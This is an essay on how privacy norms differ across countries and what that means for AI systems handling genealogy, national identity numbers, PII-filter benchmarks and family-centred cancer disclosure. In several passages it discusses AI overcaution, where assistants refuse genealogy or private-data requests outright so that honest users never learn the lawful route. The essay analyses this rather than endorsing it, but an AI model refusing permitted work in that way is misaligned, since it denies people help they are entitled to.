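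Māori often need to share their whakapapa (genealogy), and Māori data sovereignty doesn't aim to keep it secret. People who inherit shares in Māori land generally have to show the Māori Land Court how they descend from the previous owner. Tribes check whakapapa before they register members, and claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, depend heavily on the history of particular kin groups and places. Tarapa-Dewes and Kukutai also acknowledge that DNA databases can help people find families they were separated from by adoption. An assistant that treated all genealogy as too sensitive to discuss would fail many of the people the principles are for.

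### One surname and one village

A user might give an assistant a man's surname and home village and ask what community he comes from. She might say that he was her grandfather and she is writing a family history, or that he is an applicant and she is deciding whom to interview.

If the surname is Otieno and the village is near Siaya, in western Kenya, the assistant should answer the first request. The grandfather was probably Luo, and a family historian might like to know that Luo families traditionally give the name to boys born at night. The assistant should add that names and villages are imperfect evidence and that older relatives may know more. A dishonest employer could get the same answer by inventing a grandfather, but he could also ask almost any Kenyan colleague, so refusing would hinder family historians more than it would protect applicants.

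The assistant should decline to guess the applicant's ethnicity from a name. Kenya's one-third limit complicates this, because a public employer has a lawful reason to care about the ethnic balance of its staff. But the employer can ask people to declare their community, and the assistant can then calculate how many more people the employer can hire from each one. Suppose an agency has 300 staff, 98 of them from one community, and plans to hire ten more people. A third of 310 is just over 103, so at most five of the ten can come from that community.

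In Japan, the assistant shouldn't tell either user whether the village is a Buraku district. The employer is asking for exactly what the banned list would tell him, and Osaka has regulated such investigations by ordinance since 1985. The family historian has a much better claim, but the answer would also expose everyone else whose family comes from the village, and the assistant can't check that the grandfather is hers. As with the passport form in Lahore, it should give the same reply every time, whichever village the user names.

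The assistant can still point her to the municipal office, where direct descendants can request their ancestors' family registers, and to a local archive, which may hold more. It can explain what the old status terms mean and discuss Buraku history as fully as she likes. If she already knows that her family is Buraku and wants to say so in writing, it should help her, and perhaps suggest leaving out the neighbors' names and the exact address. This is somewhat over-protective, since she has to do more of the work herself, but she can still find out whether her family is Buraku.

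In New Zealand, if a user's grandfather came from a settlement on the lower Waikato, the assistant can name the tribes and kin groups associated with the area and point her to their marae, the communal meeting places, some of which are on a public map. It shouldn't say that he belonged to one of them, because many people live away from their ancestral land and a surname may have come from a marriage. The tribe can check the connection through its registration process. If she then asks for a complete tree of his living descendants, the assistant should be more cautious. She can describe the relatives she knows, but her interest in her grandfather doesn't entitle her to the birth dates and addresses of cousins who may never have heard of her.

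For the job applicant, the assistant should again refuse to guess. But if he opened his cover letter with his mountain and river, he chose to tell the employer where he comes from, and an assistant summarizing the letter should not remove those lines as sensitive information.

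## National identity numbers and the filters built to remove them

The digits of a national identity number can reveal where someone comes from. For years South Korea gave North Korean refugees numbers containing the code for Anseong, the city where their resettlement center is. An employer who knew the code could identify refugees from their job applications, and might mistake people who had grown up in Anseong for refugees.

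Countries also disagree about how secret the number should be. Anyone can ask the Swedish Tax Agency for a neighbor's number and will usually get it, whereas Americans learn to give theirs to as few people as possible. Both habits make sense because the two countries use the numbers differently. In Sweden the number works like a username, and a bank requires an electronic ID before it lets anybody into an account. American lenders and phone companies have often treated knowing the number as proof of identity, so it works like a password that its owner can hardly ever change.

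### Four numbers

| Number | What the digits encode | Who may process or publish it | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: personal identity number | Birth date and sex, plus county for many people born before 1990 | Anyone with consent or a clearly justified reason; public offices usually release it on request | Look up public records about the holder |
| South Korea: resident registration number | Birth date and sex, plus place of registration if issued before October 2020 | Generally only organizations that a specific law requires or allows to use it | Read off the birth date and sex, and pose as the holder wherever an office checks only name and number |
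| India: Aadhaar | Nothing (the number is random) | Approved bodies, for checking identity; the law generally forbids publishing it | Little with the number alone; more with a fingerprint or one-time code |
| United States: Social Security number | Nothing if issued since June 2011; earlier numbers indicate a state | Employers, banks and tax offices, among others; many states forbid displaying it publicly | Apply for credit or claim a tax refund in the holder's name, if they also have a birth date |

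The Swedish number has ten digits. The first six are the birth date, the next three are a serial number that is odd for men and even for women, and the last is a check digit that catches typing errors. Someone who knows a person's birth date is therefore missing only four digits of the number. The Korean number also starts with the birth date.

South Korea tightened its rules after several huge leaks, including one in 2011 that affected about 35 million users of two websites. Since August 2014, a company there has needed more than the holder's consent to process a national identity number. Swedish law allows processing with consent, or without it when clearly justified by the purpose, the need for secure identification or some other good reason. A Swedish gym can probably ask for the number on its membership form, but a Korean gym generally can't, even if every member agrees.

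An Aadhaar number has twelve digits, and Indian law requires them to bear no relation to the holder's attributes. In 2018 R. S. Sharma, who then led India's telecoms regulator, posted his own number on Twitter and dared people to harm him with it. Within hours strangers had posted his phone number, address and birth date. The authority that runs Aadhaar replied that these came from other public sources, not its database, and then urged Indians not to publish their numbers. Both responses were reasonable, because a random number reveals nothing by itself but can link records that could otherwise be matched only by a name many people share.

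Older American Social Security numbers were partly predictable from a person's date and state of birth. In 2009 Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross, at Carnegie Mellon University, used this information to guess the first five digits correctly on the first try for 44% of people born after 1988. Companies often ask customers to read out the remaining four digits over the phone.

Article 87 of the GDPR lets each EU member state set these conditions, as long as it provides appropriate safeguards. Sweden used this freedom to write its "clearly justified" test. Portugal's constitution forbids giving citizens a single national number. A developer that knows only the EU-wide rule therefore knows very little about what it may do with an identity number in Sweden or Portugal.

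### Sweden's people-search sites

Sweden's openness supports a trade in personal data. A complaint by noyb (2024) quotes the site MrKoll advertising people's professional training, appearances in court cases and phone numbers. Another company, Verifiera, offered a legal database with separate search fields for name, identity number and address, according to a decision by IMY, the Swedish data protection regulator.

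Both companies said that the GDPR did not apply to them because they had publishing certificates. The owner of any website or database can apply for a certificate, which gives constitutional protection for free expression. The bankers' association Finance Sweden explains that a certificate allows a site to publish personal data that the GDPR would otherwise bar.

The sites have since lost much of this protection, mainly through the courts. IMY used to think the constitution prevented it from supervising them, but changed its mind in May 2024. Two Supreme Court decisions on 25 February 2025 then altered the legal position, as the magazine publishers' association Sveriges Tidskrifter (2025) acknowledged. In a letter to the company behind Krimfup, a site with information about people's crimes, IMY said that Sweden's general exemption from the GDPR is incompatible with EU law if read as lawmakers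 intended.

A man sued the company behind Lexbase, which sells criminal judgments, because it kept publishing information about him that the state had already deleted from its criminal records. This July, the EU's Court of Justice held that merely selling such judgments online is not, in principle, journalism, as Eriksson reported in *EU-domstolen* (2026). The two sides were back in a Swedish court in October, according to Eriksson's *Efter förhandsavgörandet* (2026).

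On 3 November IMY reprimanded four companies that had together drawn about 3,800 complaints. Karpmyr reported in *IMY* (2026) that MrKoll and Upplysning had failed to respect people's right to have their data erased, while Lexbase and Krimfup had unlawfully processed information about crimes. Lexbase and Krimfup may no longer show such information when somebody searches by name, identity number or address, according to Kollega's *IMY* (2026).

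A constitutional reform would settle the matter more firmly. A government inquiry proposed one, and Svea hovrätt, an appeal court, supported it in *Yttrande över betänkandet "Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna" (SOU 2024:75)* (2025). Bankföreningen also supported it, because fraudsters use people-search sites to choose and research their victims. Sveriges Tidskrifter opposed it, arguing that the Supreme Court had made the inquiry's analysis out of date. SKR, the association of municipalities and regions, suggested allowing for a start later than 1 January 2027, and a later start now looks unavoidable. Amending the constitution takes two identical votes with an election in between. Sveriges riksdag's *Vilande grundlagsändringar* (2026) lists the amendments that passed a first vote before this September's election, and none concerns the sites. A new proposal would normally have to wait until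 after the 2030 election.

Public offices still release the identity number, so none of this makes it secret. Swedes who want to be harder to find also have to contact the sites one by one. DFRI's *How do I remove my personal data from open online websites* gives links or addresses for eight commonly used sites, four of which handle requests through Mobile BankID, a widely used electronic ID.

AI agents could soon make those removals matter less. In a letter, IMY (2025) describes a search service as one that makes large amounts of personal data available without any real selection and lets people search for a person. An agent that looked up anyone a user named would do much the same without keeping its own database.

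### How a filter finds a number

Many companies would rather remove identity numbers before a model sees or stores them. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a personal-data filter that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a laptop. The model card from OpenAI (2026) explains how it works:

1. The filter splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reads them all in one pass.
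2. For each token, it estimates the probability of 33 possible tags. One means "not personal". The other 32 combine eight labels with four positions, because a token can begin an item, continue it, end it or be the whole item.
3. A decoder picks the most probable sequence of tags that makes sense as a whole. An item can't continue, for example, before it has begun. Users can adjust the decoder to mask more or less.
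4. Other software then masks, deletes or replaces the items.

The eight labels cover private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, and also account numbers and secrets such as passwords. National identity numbers have no label of their own. In its tests of the filter, OpenAI counted identity cards, passports, driver's licenses, tax numbers and social security numbers as "account_number", the same label used for credit cards.

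This works if the aim is to hide everything, but it causes trouble when somebody needs the information. Suppose a tenant in Gothenburg pastes in her identity number and bank account number and asks an assistant to put each in the right field of a rental form. If the filter runs first, the assistant receives two identical placeholders and can't tell which is which. The filter can also hide too much. In a sample email about a product launch in OpenAI's announcement, it masks the launch date and the project's file number, although neither belongs to a private person.

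The filter has no label for religion, caste or health. If a personnel file contains the sentence "Rohan Kamble is a Dalit doctor with diabetes", the filter should remove the name and leave the rest. The model card describes this as a deliberate choice to focus on identifiers and often keep details that aren't strongly linked to a person. That may be fine for a million anonymous support messages, but in a clinic with only one Dalit doctor, everyone will know who the sentence describes.

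To fix this, a clinic would have to train the filter to mask caste as well, because instructions alone can't change its policy. OpenAI tested this kind of retraining on a set of legal and medical questions in which only information about the person asking counts as personal. At first, just 41% of what the filter flagged was personal under that definition, partly because it also flagged information about other people. After training on a tenth of the available examples, this rose to 96%. Retraining can be quick, but someone has to prepare labeled examples and know how to run it, so a small clinic is likely to keep OpenAI's definition.

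### Where the filter misses

On a standard test in English and five other European languages, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal information (its recall). OpenAI also tested other languages, using synthetic sentences with a clue, such as "my home landline number", before the personal information. Recall was 95.6% in English but 79.0% in Hindi, 71.8% in Indonesian and 71.5% in Turkish.

The model card warns that the filter may perform worse on text that isn't English, on non-Latin scripts, and on naming patterns that were rare in training. It also says the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and references that rely heavily on honorifics. Script can't be the whole problem, though, because the filter did worse on Indonesian and Turkish, which both use the Latin alphabet, than on Hindi.

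The filter works much better when the text contains a clue to what a number or date is. In English, it found every account number that followed a clue, but only 79.7% of those that stood alone. For dates, recall fell from 89.4% with a clue to 22.0% without one. The filter will therefore often miss an unlabeled birth date in a Swedish or Korean file, and that date reveals the first six digits of the identity number even if the filter masks the number itself.

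The filter also struggles when the clue is far from the number it identifies. In one test, a user says that "starlight" will stand for a national identification number, then gives the number only after a long stretch of unrelated chat. The filter missed more of these numbers as the distance grew. People sometimes talk to assistants this way, especially in long conversations.

Local formats cause further mistakes. India's instant-payment system identifies users by a username, an @ sign and a bank's code. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (Singh and Narayanan, 2025) points out that masking tools take these identifiers for email addresses. A company that masks financial details but keeps email addresses would then leave payment identifiers unmasked.

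One solution is to write separate rules for each country. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that covered about 336 types of personal information in 13 combinations of language and country. Its annotators had to learn, for example, that India's PAN is equivalent to tax numbers elsewhere. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combined country-specific patterns, including one for Aadhaar, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The combination had a recall of 60.5%, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o alone. Although the scoring gave credit only when a detector marked exactly the right characters, a company that relied on the combined system would still leave many items at least partly exposed.

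Scores like these also depend on what the test's makers counted as an identity number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel a public test set under their own written definitions. For social security numbers, the same detector output had a recall of 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the old ones. Their definition requires a clue in the surrounding text, whereas the old labels often counted numbers without one.

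Hsu and Berlin's approach avoids many false alarms, but it can disadvantage people whose numbers have a distinctive local format. One of their examples is a French request for "your 756.0754.6599.08". Many Swiss readers would recognize this as a social security number because it starts with 756, but it isn't marked in the new labels. Hsu and Berlin suggest that better definitions could fix this. Even among the credit card, social security and tax numbers included in both sets of labels, their detector found all of the English ones but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

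### A benchmark with the EU's list inside

Privacy Filter and its rivals look quite different when a test measures which personal information they find, not just how much. In *REDACT*, published in June, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) present 13,427 synthetic records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal information. Each item belongs to a high, medium or low sensitivity tier. They ran five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 per language. The table's overall score, F1, combines recall with the share of a detector's findings that are correct.

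| Detector | How it works | Overall score | Recall, high tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Written patterns plus a name recognizer | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Small model that searches for any category it is given | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model with eight fixed labels | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model with instructions | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model with instructions | 0.636 | 0.77 |

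Microsoft's Presidio filter misses 93% of the most sensitive items because no pattern of digits or punctuation identifies a religion or a diagnosis. Large language models can use the meaning of the words. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but running one over every message costs far more than running a small filter.

Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 on high-tier items is easy to misread, because the filter has no label for religion or health. Vats and colleagues explain that much of this recall comes from its broad labels for identifiers and accounts, and that categories such as religion remain difficult for it. The high tier also includes birth dates, and the filter has a label for dates. A hospital that chose the filter because of this figure might find that it masked patients' birth dates but left their diagnoses visible.

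The large models' scores may also be inflated because, as Vats and colleagues point out, synthetic text tends to state sensitive facts in distinctive words. Religion is much easier to detect in a record containing "Religion: Catholic" than in a message in which a colleague mentions leaving early on Fridays.

The tiers largely follow European law. The high tier consists of special categories from Article 9 of the GDPR, such as religion, health and ethnicity, plus criminal offenses and birth dates. Government identity numbers are in the medium tier with names and phone numbers. A Swedish identity number is therefore ranked as less sensitive than the birth date that forms its first six digits. Place of birth is in the low tier, although in Japan it can be enough to mark someone as Buraku. Caste isn't in the high tier, and a detector that ignored it could still get an excellent score on this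 test.

Even with written rules, people found the tiers hard to judge. Two annotators checked a sample of 510 items. On sensitivity tier they agreed 90.5% of the time, which sounds impressive, but their kappa was only 0.25, which is poor. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two reported figures are consistent if chance agreement was about 87%, because (0.905 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873) is roughly 0.25. Chance agreement is that high when both people use the same single answer for nearly every item.

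Suppose each annotator accepted about 93% of the tiers. Out of 1,000 items, both might object to 20, and only one of them might object to another 95. They would agree on more than 900 items, nearly all of them easy, but usually disagree about which tiers were wrong. Both annotators also judged against the same fixed rules, so the low kappa doesn't measure cultural disagreement. Annotators from Stockholm, Seoul and Patna who each used their own country's idea of sensitivity would probably agree even less.

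### Finding one person's number

Suppose a user asks an agent with web access to find the identity number and birth date of Karin Lindqvist, who lives in Uppsala. He might want to sue her over an unpaid debt, and the Swedish court form for a claim has a space for the defendant's identity number. He could also be a fraudster who wants to sound convincing when he calls her.

The agent should tell him that the Tax Agency can usually supply the number, explain what details the agency needs to find the right Karin Lindqvist, and help with the rest of the form. It shouldn't collect the number from a people-search site. The Tax Agency knows whether she has a protected identity, which Sweden gives to people who face serious threats, and can refuse to release her details. A web page may still show a number copied before she went into hiding. The agent should treat her birth date the same way, since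 it makes up most of the number.

This is a little over-protective by Swedish standards, but an honest user only has to make a phone call or send an email. OpenAI's rule against giving out private data might lead its models to refuse outright, which would be worse because the user wouldn't learn about the lawful route. Caution matters more when more people are involved. An agent could compile the names and birth dates of every pensioner on a street in minutes, and Bankföreningen's warning about fraudsters concerns this kind of list.

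Now suppose that Karen Lindquist lives in Tampa, Florida, and the user wants her Social Security number. The agent should refuse to look for the number, or even its last four digits. No public office will give it to him, so if the agent found it online, it would most likely come from a leak or a document that somebody forgot to redact. If he also had her birth date, he could try to open a credit card in her name.

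Honest users who ask for someone's Social Security number generally have another way to get what they need. A business can ask a contractor to fill in the standard tax form, and a landlord can order a credit check with a prospective tenant's permission. Someone suing in US federal court doesn't need to publish the other party's full number, since the rules allow filings to include only the last four digits and the year of birth. The Swedish court form, however, asks for the full identity number.

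Whether to disclose her birth date is harder to decide. Florida's voter file, which anyone can request, normally includes it. But an agent doesn't have to look her up just because the file is available, and a birth date is far more useful to an identity thief in Tampa than in Uppsala, where a lender should ask for electronic identification. If the user wants to know whether a court record concerns the same Karen Lindquist, he can supply the birth date he already has and the agent can check whether it matches. He might try one date after another, so the agent should stop after a wrong guess or two.

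The response should depend on which country issued the number, not on where the user is. A user in Chicago who needs Karin's Swedish number for a claim in Uppsala should get directions to the Tax Agency, while a user in Uppsala who wants an American cousin's Social Security number should get a refusal. If Karin moves to Tampa and gets an American number, the agent can still explain how to request her Swedish one, but it shouldn't reveal her birth date in doing so, because American lenders may now accept it as partial proof that a caller is Karin.

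## Health: whether a diagnosis belongs to the patient or the family

Most data protection laws treat health information as sensitive, but countries differ on who should hear a diagnosis. Under individual disclosure, the norm in North America and much of Europe, a doctor tells the patient, who decides what her relatives may know. Under family-centred disclosure, the doctor tells the relatives, who decide how much the patient learns and often which treatment she gets. *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) cites research showing that Chinese families sign between 49% and 70% of hospital consent forms, while patients sign at most 30%.

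An assistant that treats a diagnosis as the patient's information can cause a crisis in a family that expects to decide what the patient is told. If it explains a woman's own biopsy report to her, no European regulator would consider that a privacy breach, but her children may have spent weeks hiding the cancer diagnosis from her.

Telling patients their own diagnosis is a fairly recent custom in the West. In 1961, 90% of American doctors in one survey did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, 1995).

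### What 800 older people in Los Angeles thought

Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support.

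| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient decides about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. The groups differed over whether the patient should know as well.

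Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or age, but people within a group also disagreed. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" wanted the patient told about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Only 25% of Korean Americans over 80 wanted the patient told, compared with 52% of the younger ones. The interviews are three decades old, and people who visit senior centers may not represent everyone their age. Blackhall and colleagues warned doctors not to predict one patient's attitude from these figures, and suggested asking each patient how much they want to know and who should decide.

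### Japan, China and Saudi Arabia since then

Japanese courts have treated the patient and the family as almost interchangeable recipients of a diagnosis. *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan* (Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai, 2014) describes a doctor who told a woman with gallbladder cancer that she had a gallstone. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that he had no duty to tell her the truth if he judged that it could harm her. In 2002 it added that a doctor who keeps a cancer diagnosis from a patient must contact the family. In 2007 a district court held that a doctor who has told the patient does not have to tell the family.

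Practice in Japan seems to have changed a good deal. *Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* cites an older ministry study in which only 46% of terminal cancer patients had learned their diagnosis. *Impact of Diagnosis Nondisclosure on Quality of Dying in Cancer Patients* (Hiratsuka, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of 46,672 bereaved families, in which 90.6% of patients had known. Families rated the quality of dying higher on 14 of 18 measures when the patient had known. The comparison matched similar patients, but it can't prove that knowing helped, because families who conceal a diagnosis may differ in ways the survey didn't record.

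In China, about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, but half of relatives chose to conceal it, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives in Jiangsu, a prosperous coastal province. Families called a tumor "a lump" and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. Many told the patient more in stages, often after an operation had gone well. Most had also searched online for information, so other families could plausibly ask a chatbot.

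In 2018, Li and colleagues interviewed 36 patients, relatives and medical staff in Beijing and Tianjin, and the answers help explain the gap. Most of the patients and relatives thought it generally appropriate for families to control the information. But when asked what they would want if they were the patient, most people in all three groups said they would want to know. They tended to think that they were strong enough for bad news and that other people weren't. A survey like the one in Los Angeles, which asked about "the patient" and not about the person answering, is therefore a poor guide to a patient's own wishes.

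Answers from Saudi Arabia are even harder to turn into a rule. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed people at a Jeddah hospital and in shopping malls between 2019 and 2021. In a group of 203 that apparently combined patients with relatives, 171 said a patient should learn of her cancer, but 87 agreed that a doctor should withhold information if a family member asked. At least 55 people therefore gave both answers. Perhaps they wanted openness in general but trusted families to judge the exceptions. Only 36% of the group, and 7% of the doctors, thought patients should hear about a poor prognosis, so a patient may feel differently about learning her diagnosis and learning how long she has left.

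A national average can mislead about what an individual patient wants to know. Alfahmi (2022), in *Patients’ preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, cites British research in which 13% of patients wanted to hear only good news. An assistant that told every British patient everything would go against the wishes of about one in eight. Alfahmi, a Saudi bioethicist, also recounts a case from an American hospital in which a Saudi husband hid from his wife that an operation might affect her fertility. Her doctor, who had been trained to respect other cultures, allowed it. An assistant that inferred a user's nationality from her name and adjusted how much it told her could repeat the doctor's mistake with many more women.

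### HIV and abortion: the same fact in two places

Some governments act on an HIV diagnosis, though few act on a cancer diagnosis. The United Arab Emirates tests foreign workers for HIV before granting residence, and a positive result has generally meant deportation. A 2017 Indian law forbids employers to discriminate over HIV and, with few exceptions, forbids forcing anyone to disclose it. A nurse in Kochi might therefore mention her HIV medication to an assistant without much worry. If the assistant later included it in a letter to a hospital in Dubai, she could lose the job and the right to live there. Keeping the diagnosis secret can also be dangerous, because some US states can prosecute people who know they have HIV and don't tell a sexual partner.

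Telling the family first is especially risky with HIV, because the patient may fear their family. *Examining Saudi Physicians’ Approaches to Communicate Bad News and Bridging Generational Gaps* cites a study in which 59% of doctors would tell the family about an HIV diagnosis without the patient's consent. In the past, Japanese doctors sometimes concealed HIV from the patients themselves, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*. Patients who don't know they have HIV can't take precautions to protect others from infection, so the case for withholding the diagnosis is much weaker than with cancer.

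Abortion records became more dangerous in much of the United States in June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. About a dozen states now ban nearly all abortions. A record that is an ordinary medical record in Seattle may be evidence in Texas, usually against whoever provided the abortion or helped, since most bans don't punish the patient. Private messages can also be evidence. Even before the ruling, police in Nebraska, which then banned abortion after 20 weeks, obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and the mother later went to prison.

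HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers clinics and insurers but generally not what someone types into a consumer chatbot. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 partly to fill this gap. The act covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future health, including reproductive care, gender-affirming care, symptoms, medication and genetic data. It also covers precise location data that could show someone seeking care, and health facts that a company infers from other data. If a shop's software guesses that a customer is pregnant from purchases that include lotion, the guess counts as health data but the lotion purchase does not.

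A company needs a person's consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a service the person asked for, and it needs their signed authorization to sell the data. The Act also bans using a virtual boundary around a clinic to track visitors or send them ads. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose data a company collects in the state, so it can cover a woman who drives from Idaho, which bans nearly all abortions, to a clinic in Spokane. Companies may still use health data to investigate acts that are illegal under Washington or federal law. That exception doesn't cover acts that are illegal only in Idaho, but the Act can't stop an Idaho court from ordering a company to hand over data.

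Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, says the company may collect diagnoses, medication, precise location and information from which it could infer health data. The policy covers personal use of Claude. It permits using the data to investigate "unlawful or criminal activity" but doesn't specify whose law decides what is unlawful, which the woman from Idaho would want to know.

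The Act also assumes that people hand over their own data. If a son uploads his mother's biopsy report, a literal reading would require the company to get her consent before collecting it, because she hasn't asked the company for anything.

### A chatbot in Mumbai and an American answer key

A woman whose period is late may want different kinds of discretion in different places. In Texas she may want no record that she might have been pregnant. In Mumbai, where sex before marriage is taboo, she may not want an AI assistant to assume that she has had sex.

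Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot from the Mumbai women's charity Myna Mahila Foundation, answers a question about a late period tactfully, listing common causes and suggesting a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The answer lost marks on HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health chatbots, because the marking criterion required an explicit recommendation to take a test if the user is sexually active.

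Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, found this while checking why the chatbot, Myna Bolo, scored so badly on HealthBench. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The researchers had a language model pick out the questions on sexual and reproductive health, and two native Hindi speakers checked the selection. This left 637 conversations, of which 330 consisted of a single question. Myna Bolo answered 244 of these, and HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores. The two Hindi speakers then read the answers for recurring problems and described seven cases.

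When someone asked whether she could breastfeed in public, Myna Bolo answered that no Indian law forbids it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The criterion required the answer to state that US law protects breastfeeding in public. Asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, Myna Bolo answered that it is free in Indian government hospitals, but the criterion required information about American insurance coverage and prices, which can reach $1,300 or more.

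Some of the other lost marks look deserved. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended Indian fish such as rohu but didn't list the ones to avoid. Dey and colleagues call the expected list largely American, but it includes shark and king mackerel, and Mumbai's markets sell shark and a close relative of king mackerel. Myna Bolo's answer to a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and cried every day was also inadequate, even though it included local remedies. It suggested turmeric milk, meditation and herbal tea, and recommended a doctor only if the feelings persisted.

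The study doesn't report how many of the 244 answers lost marks because of American assumptions, so it's unclear how much of the low score they explain. Two of its authors work for the foundation that made the chatbot, and the study tested only English questions, although many of Myna Bolo's users write in Hindi or Marathi. Still, the breastfeeding and coil cases show a fault that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The questions didn't say where the user lived, but the answers were graded as if the user lived in the United States. A developer that trained its assistant to score well on such questions would be teaching it to make the same assumption. Dey and colleagues would keep HealthBench but add dated, region-specific checks that give credit for locally correct answers. A test of privacy norms needs the same kind of checks, because "may the husband see this result?" has no correct answer unless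 the question states where the couple lives and what the wife wants.

### A mother's biopsy report

A son in Nanjing, Jeddah or Chicago uploads his mother's biopsy report, which shows she has colon cancer. He asks the assistant to explain it to him, then to write a version for her that hides the diagnosis.

The case against helping him starts with her right to know, since the information is about her and she will have to live with whatever treatment follows. Li and colleagues interviewed a leukemia patient whose husband had told her only that she had "some problems". She therefore turned down a bone marrow transplant each time her doctor recommended it, and accepted only when she discovered the truth more than a year later. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* describes a Saudi woman whose children told her that her terminal colon cancer was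 a treatable infection, and who died without a chance to settle her affairs or say goodbye.

The son can reply that he only wants to wait. Families in Jiangsu often told the patient after surgery, when they had some good news to go with the bad. That is a strong reply if his mother has nothing to decide in the meantime, but a colon cancer patient usually has to agree to an operation soon.

She might also prefer not to know. One of the Beijing and Tianjin patients hoped to learn about her illness "slowly, very slowly", and a right to information doesn't oblige anyone to use it. But this wish is hers to express, so her son can't assume it. He could ask her, "If the doctors find something serious, do you want to hear all of it, or shall I deal with them?" The best objection to asking is that a frightened woman will guess the diagnosis from the question. She may, but patients often work it out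 anyway from new medicines and relatives who stop talking when they walk in.

The son's strongest argument is probably the family's role. He and his sister may know their mother far better than any doctor, and they will nurse her and pay the bills. Blackhall and colleagues argue that forcing individual choice on a patient who values family decisions can itself be paternalistic. If she has always left such matters to her children, an assistant that lectures her son about autonomy is imposing a foreign custom on her.

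However, a family rarely has one opinion. In one Jiangsu family, the eldest uncle and the brother who paid most of the bills decided that a grandmother shouldn't know her diagnosis, and everybody else went along. The assistant hears from only one relative, who may be the uncle or a grandchild who disagrees. Even if the whole family agrees, the patient may be like most of the people in Beijing and Tianjin, who approved of family control for others but not for themselves.

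The request also involves the assistant's own honesty, because the son wants it to write something that his mother will believe and that he knows is misleading. He could argue, correctly, that doctors choose gentle words every day, that leaving something out isn't lying, and that he will write the note himself if the assistant refuses. These points justify a gentle note but not a false one. A page that looks like a biopsy report and gives the result as "inflammation" carries the hospital's authority, unlike the son's own reassurance, and his mother might show it to another doctor or rely on it to refuse surgery.

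The assistant should explain the report to the son. It can't check whether his mother agreed to share it, but he already has the report, and in many hospitals the doctor would have told him first. The assistant should decline to alter the report or to write that she doesn't have cancer. It can instead offer a short note saying that the test found a growth that needs treatment and that the doctor will tell her as much or as little as she wants.

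That last part matters because the word "growth" alone could mislead her, just as "lump" misled patients in Jiangsu. It also has to be true. Doctors in Beijing and Tianjin often put off patients whose families had asked for silence, so the assistant should advise the son to confirm that the doctor will answer her questions. It should also ask him when she has to decide about treatment, since she needs to know what the operation is for before then.

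The assistant should give the same answer in Nanjing, Jeddah and Chicago. Local practice can change the advice about how to approach the doctor, but the assistant can't infer from it what this particular woman wants. If she uploads the report herself the next day and asks what it says, she wants to know, and the assistant should tell her, starting gently and giving as much detail as she asks for.

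## How well models know local norms: a test in 90 societies

A developer could tell its assistant to follow local custom when a son in Nanjing wants to hide his mother's diagnosis. That works only if the model knows the custom in Nanjing and how it differs from the custom in Chicago. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models know such differences by comparing four models with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged everyday behavior.

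The survey combined 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant. People rated the 150 combinations from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). None of the behaviors consists of passing on a fact about somebody, so the study doesn't measure privacy norms directly. But privacy norms, like the norms in the survey, depend on the situation and are mostly unwritten.

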